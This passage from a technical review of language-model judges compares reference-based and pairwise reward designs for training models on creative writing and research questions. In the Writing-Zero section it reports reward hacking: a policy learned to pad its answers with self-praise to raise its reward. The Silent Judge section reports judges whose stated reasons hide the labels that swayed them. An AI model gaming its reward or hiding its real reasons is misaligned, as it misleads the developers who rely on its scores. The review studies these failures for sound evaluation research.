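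Calvo Figueras and Agerri then added questions that people had rated in a related competition with 13 entries, which tripled the bank to about 69 questions per passage. Claude's kappa rose to 0.41, and the share of useful questions that matched nothing fell to 5%. A simple similarity program did slightly better than Claude, at 0.48, though Calvo Figueras and Agerri still call Claude the most reliable method.

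The remaining 5% may not be a random sample of good questions. The bank came from the output of 13 earlier systems, so a new system that resembles them will match it more often than one with a different approach. The scoring rule therefore penalizes original questions most, even if the judge is unbiased, and changing the judge's prompt would not fix this.

A model could score well with repetitive questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average of the 11 models tested, with 56.7% of its questions counted as useful, although it often reused the formula "What evidence supports the claim that…". Its questions were about half as varied as those of o4-mini, which scored 54.1%. Two Qwen models were even more repetitive and scored lower.

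A better rule would have a person label the unmatched questions. With the small bank, that person would read about a third of the questions, and fewer as the bank grew. Each newly labeled question could join the bank, so a good idea would go uncredited only until someone had read it once. Dropping unmatched questions from the score would be less work, but it would reward a model for irrelevant questions, because most unmatched questions are bad.

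Essays would be harder to match than critical questions. A critical question asks for one thing, so "asks for the same information" is a fairly clear test. But an essay makes many claims, and two essays can share a thesis while one argues for it well and the other badly, so a bank of essays would need both weak and strong examples for each position.

### Turning the answer into its own reference

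Even a large bank of references may contain nothing similar to an unusual answer. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by making a new reference for every answer. A language model first revises the answer to follow the instruction better, or to improve on a criterion such as fluency. The judge then grades the original with the revised version as its reference. An essay with an unusual argument would get a reference with the same argument, if the reviser keeps it.

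The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings on four tasks.

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Revised answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |
| Summaries | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Translations | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |

Human references helped most with translations and made judging worse for story endings. A smaller judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse on stories with a human reference (0.088) than without one (0.257). Revised references reversed this loss for both judges, but were barely better than no reference. For stories, removing the reference would have achieved nearly the same result with half the model calls.

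The human references for translations resembled the answers much more closely than those for story endings did, with average similarity scores of 65 and 13. Reference anchoring would produce this pattern, because a judge pulled towards the reference makes more mistakes when good answers look unlike it. The pattern doesn't prove anchoring, since translation also differs from storytelling in having a source text that limits what a correct answer can contain.

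In pairwise comparison, revised references raised GPT-4's agreement with people from 81.2% to 83.0% on MT-Bench and from 70.9% to 72.9% on AlpacaFarm, another set of general instructions. The AlpacaFarm gain could be due to chance, since it was measured on 501 pairs. On LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, agreement rose from 72.6% to 79.0%. A majority vote over three attempts without a reference raised agreement only to 74.9%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain.

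#### How a revision can hide a fault

If the reviser misses a fault, the fault stays in the reference. The reviser even has instructions to return the answer unchanged if it is already good enough. If an essay misstates Kant's view and the reviser doesn't notice, the judge finds the same claim in the reference, which seems to confirm it. An independently written reference would more often expose the mistake.

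Zhang and colleagues report that revision usually corrects errors. In one case, an answer converted 15°C to 77°F and the reviser changed this to the correct 59°F. On LLMBar, a language model rated the correctness of the original answers at about 3.2 out of 5 and that of the revised ones at 4.75. But a language model may overlook the same errors as the reviser, so these ratings aren't strong evidence about the errors that matter most. On the same benchmark, fresh answers from GPT-4 worked about as well as references as its revisions did (79.9% against 79.0%), which suggests that adapting the reference adds little when a task has one right answer.

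One of the paper's story examples shows a subtler problem. The story begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the ending, he brings apples from class, drops them, begins to "throw them back up" and has a hard time. In the reviser's version, the child drops his apples and tosses them around while trying to pick them up. With that version as a reference, the judge raised its score from 1 to 3 out of 5, closer to the human rating of 3.8.

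The paper counts the new score as an improvement, and it is one by the human rating. But the reviser supplied a sensible reading that the original may not have had. A reviser could likewise fill a gap in an essay's argument, and the judge might then read the missing step into the original.

The reviser could also make the opposite error, because its instructions don't require it to keep the conclusion. If it treats promises to the dead as binding, it might soften the dissenting essay's thesis in an attempt to improve it. The judge would then compare the essay with a reference that partly contradicts it. For essays, the instructions should require the reviser to preserve the thesis and correct only facts and reasoning.

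Pairwise comparison also requires choosing which answer to revise into a reference. Zhang and colleagues found that revising one answer on its own produced a reference unlike the other answer, which favoured the revised one. Merging both answers produced incoherent text. They instead picked one at random to revise and showed the reviser the other as guidance. Random choice prevents a consistent advantage for either side over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on which answer was revised.

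### How many references, and how different

In the dialogue experiment, correlation with human ratings rose sharply until there were three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Oh and colleagues found little gain beyond about five paraphrases, and Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than 20 may not be worthwhile. With language-model judges, Shi and colleagues gained almost nothing from using more than three.

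A plateau in average agreement doesn't mean that the references cover every good answer. Suppose 2% of good essays make the release argument, and the references are a random sample of good essays. The chance that at least one of $n$ references makes that argument is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

The chance is 15% with 8 references and 75% with 69. Agreement would hardly change, because so few essays depend on the difference. This may be why the bank of critical questions still lacked good questions at a size where the dialogue measures had long stopped improving.

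The evidence on spread among references concerns their wording. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Multiple References Era*, had GPT-3.5 write 40 extra translations of each sentence and discarded those that were too similar. A version of BLEU ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as people 74.1% of the time with one reference, 79.6% with all the extra ones and 81.3% after the filter. But for individual sentences, the filter slightly lowered BLEU's correlation with human ratings in all three language pairs. More varied wording helped to rank systems but not to grade single answers, which is what a judge of essays has to do.

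The newest results for language-model judges are also discouraging for creative work. The vote that Shi and colleagues tested raised agreement by 1.7 points on ordinary instructions and 1.1 on summaries, but by just 0.1 on MT-Bench, the only dataset in the test with creative writing and role-play.

When the judge saw three references at once, agreement on MT-Bench was 78.1% when it was asked to judge overall similarity and 74.8% when it was asked for the best match with any one reference. For translation measures, the best match worked better than the average, so a rule that suits a similarity measure may not suit a language-model judge.

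Nobody appears to have tested a language-model judge with references that defend opposite positions, so we don't know how the anchoring effect changes as the positions move further apart. To build a set of opposing references, a designer would have to assign each position to a human or machine writer and check that the resulting essays are equally good.

The two-sided test proposed for the non-exhaustive instruction could fill this gap with two additions. The judge would also score each essay with both references in the prompt, and the set would include a third, equally good essay whose argument appears in neither reference. If the two references' effects on the judge cancel out, the essays on either side should score the same. The third essay's score would show whether the judge now accepts a wider range of good arguments or only the two in the references.

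## Training models for creative writing by pairwise comparison without references

A good answer may resemble none of the references in a judge's prompt, however many there are. Pairwise comparison without references leaves them out, so they can't anchor the judge's decision, though the judge can still have other biases.

Three recent systems use such comparisons as rewards when training models on open-ended tasks. Their experiments mostly compare pairwise rewards with pointwise ones. None compares training with and without a reference, so they don't show how much anchoring the design prevents.

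### How verdicts become rewards

The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs. The simplest reward for an answer $o_i$ is its win rate against the rest of the group:

$$R(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j}$$

Here $y_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes four stories, which makes six pairs. Story A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A.

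| Story | Wins | Win rate | Advantage | Bradley–Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 3 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 3 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 1 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 1 |

The advantage here is a story's win rate minus the group's average win rate, which is always 0.5. Unlike in the GRPO formula given earlier, the result isn't divided by the standard deviation. Training then favours stories like A and B.

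The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores. It gives each answer a strength $\gamma$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. If story A has a strength of 3 and C has a strength of 1, A should beat C three times in four. A's expected number of wins is 0.5 against B and 0.75 each against C and D, for a total of 2, which matches the number it won.

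When every answer is compared with every other, Bradley–Terry ranks them in the same order as their win rates. It is more useful when answers have been compared with different opponents, because a win over a strong opponent then counts for more. It also needs some mixed results, since the estimated strength of an answer that wins every comparison grows without limit.

Developers also use Bradley–Terry to train a scalar reward model on pairs of answers. The model learns to give a higher score to the answer that people preferred in each pair. It scores each answer separately, so the reward is pointwise.

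Comparing all pairs of $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ verdicts, which is 6 for four answers, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Running each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. Pointwise scoring needs only one verdict per answer.

### Rubric Curriculum RL: a model that judges its own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to write short fiction without human labels or a stronger judge. The judge is a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B from before training. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and each story's win rate is its reward.

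The method assumes that a model can recognise a better story more easily than it can write one. To check this, the researchers had the model write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, favoured the chosen stories over stories written in a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates.

They also derive a formula for how much quality the model gains by choosing between two of its own answers:

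$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two answers, and $\nu$ is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Under idealised assumptions, one small training step improves the policy in proportion to this gain. But if the judge tends to prefer worse stories, $\nu$ is negative and training makes the policy worse.

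#### One criterion at a time

The judge compares two stories on one criterion at a time, starting with how well they follow the prompt, rather than deciding which is better overall. Training adds a criterion every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so when five are active, each of the four earlier ones counts for 1/8.

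The researchers trained models on single criteria before choosing 100 steps. Each model kept improving on its criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Changing the target before that point gives the model less time to exploit any one criterion.

Comparing stories on each criterion separately also makes it clearer why a story won. If an overall verdict gives 13 criteria equal weight, each contributes only 1/13 of the difference the judge responds to. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, in close comparisons, the overall verdict gives about 1/169 as much information about a criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. Separate comparisons require 28 pairs times 13 criteria, or 364 comparisons per prompt by the end of training. The researchers suggest that tournaments could reduce this number.

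Originality comes last in the sequence, at step 1,200 of 1,300, so for most of training the judge does not have to assess it.

#### Pairwise against pointwise rewards

Motwani and colleagues tested the pairwise reward and the gradual introduction of criteria separately. Scores on the first two benchmarks are the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the untrained one, with GPT-5.2 as judge. LechMazur is a rubric score, and the untrained model scored 77.0 on it.

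| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | All at once | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Pairwise | All at once | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Pointwise | Gradual | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Pairwise | Gradual | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |

The pairwise reward did better on every benchmark, whether the criteria were introduced gradually or all at once. Its advantage was 12 to 18 points on FictionBench, 7 to 8 on Creative Writing v3, and 1 to 2 on LechMazur. The small gain on LechMazur could mean that rubric scores are less sensitive to differences between stories, or that training on pairwise verdicts mainly helps a model win pairwise verdicts.

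Adding criteria gradually made much less difference to these scores. With pairwise rewards, it raised the FictionBench win rate by 4.3 points, but win rates across three runs with the criteria in random order ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%. A single FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories. Each compared 500 pairs, and they chose the trained model over the untrained one 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, whereas they would have agreed on about 38% if they had chosen independently at that rate. This is good evidence that the stories improved. But the annotators didn't compare them with stories from the pointwise-trained model, so the human study doesn't establish that the pairwise reward caused the improvement.

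On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the full method raised the score by 14.6 points and the version with pointwise rewards by 13.4. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can check many health criteria directly, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. Comparison seems to help most with qualities that are hard to rate on a scale, such as emotional effect.

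### Writing-Zero: a random opponent from the group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of comparisons by choosing one answer from the group at random and comparing the others only with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats the chosen one and −1 otherwise. A group of 16 then needs about 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

The rewards depend on which story is the opponent. In the group of four stories above, if C is the opponent, A and B get +1 and D gets −1. If A is the opponent, D gets +1 while B and C get −1, although D won only one of its three comparisons. Averaged over the three possible opponents, A's reward is +1/3 and D's is −1/3. The rewards therefore follow the win rates on average, but any single update is noisier.

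Training skips a prompt if the opponent turns out to be unusually strong or weak. With 16 answers, this happens when at least 13 get the same reward. Jia and colleagues also considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the opponent, but the policy would soon write better answers than that one.

The judge is a Qwen3-32B model that the team trained on human preferences, mainly for Chinese writing. For each pair of answers, it writes principles suited to the task, then a critique, then a score out of 10 for each answer. The table compares two policies trained from the same base model, one with this judge and one with a scalar reward model.

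| | Pairwise judge | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own writing test | 3.84 | 2.83 |
| WritingBench | 8.29 | 8.87 |
| Average length of answer | 1,292 | 1,872 |
| Average length of unnecessary explanation | 58 | 417 |

The two benchmarks rank the policies differently. Jia and colleagues attribute the scalar-trained policy's higher WritingBench score to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. That policy had learned to add long passages praising its own work, and some of its answers had become unreadable. It scored low on the team's own test, though that test also relies on a scoring model that the team trained.

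Part of the pairwise policy's large lead on that test comes from this breakdown. When both methods started from a model already trained on examples, the scores were much closer, at 3.93 and 3.69. People compared 166 pairs of answers from these two policies. They preferred the pairwise-trained policy 28 times and the other 18 times, a difference that could be due to chance, and judged the remaining 120 pairs to be ties.

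The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of the team's creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model, which had far more training data. As Liu and colleagues found with their reasoning judges, a judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise judging.

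### Open Rubric System: new criteria for every pair

The same group later built a judge that writes its criteria after reading both answers. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge first list the important differences between the answers, then turn them into criteria with weights. On each criterion $k$, the judge gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better). A program outside the judge combines the verdicts using the weights $w_k$:

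$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In comparing the two essays on promises to the dead, the judge might favor the dissenting essay for answering a serious objection and the other for being much easier to follow. If the first criterion has a weight of 3 and a verdict of +1 for the dissenting essay, and the second has a weight of 1 and a verdict of −2, the weighted average is 0.25 and the dissenting essay wins.

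Writing criteria for each pair could remove some of the loopholes in fixed rubrics. Jia and colleagues also criticise rubrics that describe an ideal answer in the style of a reference. When they wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench v2, a general set of preference pairs, fell from 90.7% to 86.2%. But a judge that has read both answers may already prefer one and choose criteria that favour it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't rule this out.

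The pairwise judge's accuracy averaged 89.4% over four benchmarks, compared with 86.1% for a pointwise version. The team then trained the same policy with each kind of reward. Its average score on five public tests was 71.3 with pairwise rewards, 69.4 with pointwise rewards and 68.4 with a scalar reward model. None of the five tests scores stories or essays. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the order was reversed, with 81.2 for pairwise rewards, 81.6 for pointwise rewards and 82.2 for the scalar reward model.

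Writing criteria for each pair takes a lot of compute, even with one random opponent per group. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step.

### Benchmarks with one fixed opponent

Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard compare every model with the same opponent, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that mid-ranked models make the best opponents. A prompt helps to rank two models only if their results against the opponent differ. This happened 45% of the time when the opponent was o3 and 61% of the time when it was o3-mini, the best opponent on this measure.

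The choice of opponent affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Detecting that one model beats another in 55% of informative comparisons takes 617 such comparisons, which means 1,372 prompts with o3 as the opponent and 1,012 with o3-mini, both more than the 750 in Arena-Hard. The final ranking also matched the ranking from human votes less closely with o3 as the opponent (a rank correlation of 0.32) than with Qwen3 32B (0.58). Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing the opponent matters about as much as choosing the judge.

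The same reasoning applies to training. If a fixed opponent beat every answer in the group, all the rewards would be −1 and the policy would learn nothing. An opponent drawn from the same group is less likely to be that much better, and it improves as the policy does.

Motwani and colleagues measure how much a model improved by comparing it with its untrained version, which is a natural opponent for that purpose. A fixed opponent could still introduce something like anchoring if it made one kind of answer look better by contrast. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured rankings of models, so their results don't show whether this happens.

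### How well pairwise judges match readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one. To make the votes more meaningful, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and required a clear difference within each pair. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes, and balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time.

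| Judge | Agreement with readers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1 |
| Best models trained on LitBench | 78 |

The trained models had learned from another 43,827 pairs. Training one kind to reason before giving a verdict lowered its agreement to 72%. The untrained judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

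During training, however, a judge compares stories by the same model, which may differ less than stories by different people. Fein and colleagues also tested this case, using 64 stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote for each of 40 prompts. A LitBench-trained model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and readers preferred its pick for best only 56.4% of the time. An earlier version of the paper (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

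The trained model also transferred poorly to other kinds of writing. On five other preference datasets, most of them about edited or machine-written text, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% and was within four points of chance on four.

#### Arguments in pairs

Arguments resemble the essays on promises more than stories do. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare arguments on the same debate topic. The models judged logical quality (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the argument would persuade its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement).

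The dataset contains 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 human comparisons. If the topics are about equal in size, that is roughly a third of all possible pairs, so the rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the incomplete results. The best judge, Llama-70B, agreed with the human verdicts with a kappa of 0.49. Its rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure.

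That is moderate agreement, but only one crowdworker labelled each pair, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed. The judges gave different labels across three runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases, so much of their disagreement with people reflects stable differences in judgement rather than random variation. The scores don't show whether the judges favoured particular positions on the topics.

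### False labels that change the verdict

A judge that sees no reference can still be swayed by other information. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added false labels to 100 pairs of LitBench stories and 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations. A label might date a text to 1950 or 2025, or attribute it to a person or a language model. They then swapped the two labels and measured how often the judge still chose the first text.

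| Swapped labels | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 16 | 4 | 30 | 16 |
| Human or language model | 16 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Human or unknown source | 14 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points, and all of them favour the label named first. With 100 pairs per condition, the smallest changes could be due to chance, but the largest, such as GPT-4o's 30-point preference for explanations labelled as new, are unlikely to be. Calling an explanation's author an expert moved GPT-4o's verdicts 18 points in its favour, compared with 7 for calling the author human.

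The judges' stated reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels, so a developer reading them would not have noticed the problem. Such explanations could also hide anchoring, because a judge that marks an essay down for differing from the reference may cite a weakness in the argument instead.

GPT-4o and Gemini also chose the first story more often than the second in most conditions, usually 60% to 80% of the time. This is position bias, unless the better story came first unusually often.

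In training, the developer can simply leave labels out, but the policy could still write something similar into its answers. The policy in *Writing-Zero* did much the same when it included passages of self-praise, telling the reward model how good the answer was.

### Whose taste becomes the standard

Without a reference, the standard comes from the judge and any criteria it receives. *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses 13 criteria, interpreted by a 4-billion-parameter model as it was before training. Human annotators preferred the results, which shows that this model's judgments overlap with theirs, but the size of the preference varied among other judges. On Creative Writing v3, the trained model beat the untrained one in 69.3% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude's rubric score for the trained model was slightly lower than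 for the untrained one, 40.0 against 40.8.

Training a judge on human choices replaces the model's preferences with those of a particular group of people. Fein and colleagues looked for features that predicted which LitBench stories won. Stories with detailed inner thoughts, dark humour or jokes about storytelling itself were more likely to win. Long passages of world-building made a story more likely to lose, and sustained first-person narration was the strongest predictor of losing among the features they listed. A policy trained on these preferences could learn to avoid the first person, even though first-person narration is not a flaw in itself.

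Win rates can enlarge a small preference, as in the GRPO and DPO examples, and this makes a judge that gives the same verdict every time riskier than a noisy one. For example, four essays on the promise question might be equally good, with one dissenting. If the judge's slight preference for the majority position decides every comparison with the dissenting essay, that essay has a win rate of 0 and the others average 0.67. If the preference only shifts the odds, so that the dissenting essay loses 55% of the time, its win rate is 0.45 and the others average about 0.52.

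A developer can replace a one-sided reference more easily than a judge's opinions, but asking the judge narrower questions may help. If the essays are about promises, for example, the judge's own opinion about promises is less likely to affect its answer to "Which essay answers its strongest objection better?" than to "Which essay is better?"

### Does the trained model still write varied stories?

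The available evidence on variety is indirect. Motwani and colleagues report entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy at the end of training was 73% of its starting value with pointwise rewards and a fixed rubric, and 93% with their full method. Pairwise comparison doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference, because when they removed the gradual introduction of criteria, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps.

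They also scored how often the stories repeated phrases (lower is better). The full method scored 7.5, the untrained model 11.5 and the pointwise one 13.6. In *Open Rubric System*, entropy fell early in training, then rose and settled at a higher level. Jia and colleagues add, based on a few example answers, that their policy expressed clearer opinions than one trained with a scalar reward model.

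All these measures concern wording or tone. A model could score well on them and still give every story the same ending, or defend the same side of every debate in different words.

In one experiment, Motwani and colleagues rewarded variety directly by giving a small bonus to stories whose internal representations in the model differed from those of the other stories in the group. The LechMazur score rose from 80.9 to 82.2, but the win rate against the untrained model fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on FictionBench and from 69.3% to 48.9% on Creative Writing v3. The judge may have undervalued unusual stories, or the bonus may have made stories different in ways that no reader would enjoy. Human ratings of the same stories could distinguish between these explanations.

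A more direct test would be to have the model write 50 stories for each prompt before and after training, and ask readers to group them by plot. For the promise question, counting the essays on each side would be enough. If 15 of 50 essays dissented before training and 2 did afterwards, the policy would have lost most of its variety, but the win rate could still have gone up because the judge never compares more than two essays at a time.

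## RQ-Bench: judging the novelty of research questions

Without a reference, a judge has to distinguish original answers from merely odd ones on its own. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduced RQ-Bench to test this ability on research questions. The benchmark measures how closely judges agree with humans about novelty, not how much they penalize answers for differing from a reference. Its main finding is that judges rated machine-written questions as more novel than human experts did, which is the opposite of anchoring.

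### Reconstructing the question behind a paper

A research question states what to find out without committing to a method. Research questions are often implicit in papers, so Sinhahajari and colleagues used language models to reconstruct them. They started with about 200,000 computer-science papers from January 2025 to April 2026. They kept the most-cited 10% in each subfield, then removed any that had not appeared at a conference or in a journal.

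For each paper, a model picked the earlier works that had influenced it most. Other models summarised the paper's contributions and listed the gaps it addressed in the earlier works. Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned the gaps and contributions from 746 papers into 1,434 questions. People checked 50 of the questions against their papers and agreed that the papers addressed all 50.

Sinhahajari and colleagues treat these questions as reference points because real researchers pursued them, but not as the only valid questions the earlier works could inspire. Six models read the same earlier works and wrote five questions each time, which rarely matched the researchers' own. On a scale where 1 means the same topic but a different question and 3 means a paraphrase, the closest of the five averaged between 1.00 and 1.33. A judge that used the researchers' question as an answer key would have failed nearly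 all the generated questions, regardless of their merit.

### Scoring questions alone and side by side

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each question from 0 to 3 on three criteria. Originality measures how far the question's framing goes beyond the earlier works. Gap addressing measures whether the question targets something those works leave open. Non-obviousness ranges from 0, for the next experiment any reader would propose, to 3, for a striking angle that the earlier works don't hint at. The prompt told the judges to compare questions only with the earlier works and to ignore what they knew about the wider field.

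In the standalone setting, the judge saw one question at a time. In the comparative setting, it saw the authors' question alongside one model's five questions, without being told which was the authors'. In both settings, the model won if its highest-scoring question beat the authors' question. When the two judges' results are combined, a win requires both judges to prefer one of the model's questions to the authors' question, though not necessarily the same one. A loss means that at least one judge preferred the authors' question to all five.

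The table shows GPT-5.5's combined results on non-obviousness, in percent.

| Setting | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 27.2 | 59.1 | 13.7 |
| Comparative | 49.1 | 36.8 | 14.1 |

Showing the questions together removed many ties, and GPT-5.5's share of wins rose by almost as much as the share of ties fell. The best questions from Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, won only 20.4% of comparisons in the comparative setting, so the judges did not favour every model this way.

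Fewer ties can be an improvement. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that coarse pointwise scores tied in 67% of comparisons between chatbot answers. When a judge had to choose the better of two answers, pairwise judging captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 21.1% for pointwise scores. In RQ-Bench, however, the judges tied less often but leaned in a direction that the experts rejected.

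### Experts and judges on the same 50 pairs

Two experts compared 50 of the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's best question for the same earlier works. They used the judges' rubric for non-obviousness and did not know who had written which question. The table gives the results as percentages of pairs.

| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
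| Expert 1 | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| Expert 2 | 56 | 38 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 82 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 | 52 | 30 |

One pair starts from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The authors' question is how tree search could give language models feedback on each step as they learn to reason. GPT-5.5's question is what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under the entering-king rule, which settles some games where the kings have crossed the board. Both experts chose the authors' question, while both judges chose GPT-5.5's. The shogi question may well be new, but it matters to far fewer people.

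The experts said many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier works.

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs and the judges agreed with each other on 52%, while an expert and a judge agreed on 22% to 40%. The experts would have agreed on 49% by chance, because both often chose the authors' question, so their kappa works out to only about 0.21. The kappa between experts and judges is about 0.05, which means their verdicts on individual pairs were almost unrelated.

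The difference in overall preference is the firmer result. It is very clear for Expert 1, who chose the authors' question 39 times and GPT-5.5's 7 times, but Expert 2's split of 28 to 19 could be due to chance.

### Was the comparison fair?

Taking the best of five questions favours the model. If a judge liked the model's five questions and the authors' one equally on average and never gave ties, one of the model's would come first 5/6 of the time, or 83%. Gemini's comparative win rate for GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark was below this, at 79.3%, so it doesn't show that Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's typical question to the authors'.

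The 50 expert pairs have a related problem, because the experts did not choose which of GPT-5.5's five questions went into each pair. It was presumably the one the judges had scored highest. If the experts had picked their own favourite from the five, GPT-5.5 would probably have won more often. Still, the experts did not prefer the questions the judges selected to the authors' questions.

The questions drawn from the finished papers also had advantages. Gemini wrote them after reading about each paper's contributions, so some, like the tree-search question, already contain the paper's main idea. The generating models were given only the earlier works and were told not to introduce themes from outside, so some of the narrowness that the experts disliked came from following instructions.

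These advantages make RQ-Bench a poor test of whether GPT-5.5 asks worse questions than researchers do. They matter less for testing the judges, which were given the same questions as the experts. But the prompt required the judges to set aside knowledge of the field, which experts can't easily do. The experts also came only from language processing and machine learning, and experts in other fields might weigh specificity differently.

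### Asking directly about narrowness

Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure a question's narrowness by how similar its meaning was to the earlier works' contributions. By that measure, the authors' questions were closer to the earlier works than the generated ones were, so similarity did not capture what the experts had noticed.

They then had the judges score source-boundedness, from 0 for a question about a broader problem to 3 for one that directly studies or adjusts the earlier paper's own method. Gemini rated the authors' question as less source-bound in 82% of the 50 pairs, and DeepSeek in 90%. The judges could therefore recognise that GPT-5.5's questions were narrower, but they had still rated those questions as less obvious.

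The next table shows how often the judges' choice on each criterion matched the experts' choice on non-obviousness, in percent.

| Judge's criterion | Expert 1 and Gemini | Expert 1 and DeepSeek | Expert 2 and Gemini | Expert 2 and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 22 | 28 | 40 | 34 |
| Source-boundedness | 72 | 76 | 46 | 50 |

The new criterion brought the judges much closer to Expert 1 and somewhat closer to Expert 2. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched the experts 78% and 56% of the time, more often than either judge did. The criterion corrected the judges' overall preference for GPT-5.5, but there is little evidence that it helped them recognise the generated questions that the experts liked.

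In another experiment, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new questions without the instructions that had encouraged narrow ones. With Gemini also as the judge, the average source-boundedness of the least narrow question fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. But the judge gave these broader questions less credit for novelty, with the best originality score falling from 2.39 to 1.90 and the best non-obviousness score from 1.81 to 1.46.

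The rubric may be partly responsible. It gives full marks for originality to any framing absent from the earlier works, and those works are less likely to contain the framing of a more specific question.

The experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new pairs. They may have disliked something besides narrowness, although both judges still rated most of the new questions in these pairs as more source-bound than the authors'.

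### Writing a criterion for originality

RQ-Bench suggests that a quality rubric should name the kinds of false novelty the judge should discount. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested this more directly by pairing research ideas that peer reviewers had praised as novel with ideas from a simple generator, which it assumed were less novel. To check that assumption, a blinded expert compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

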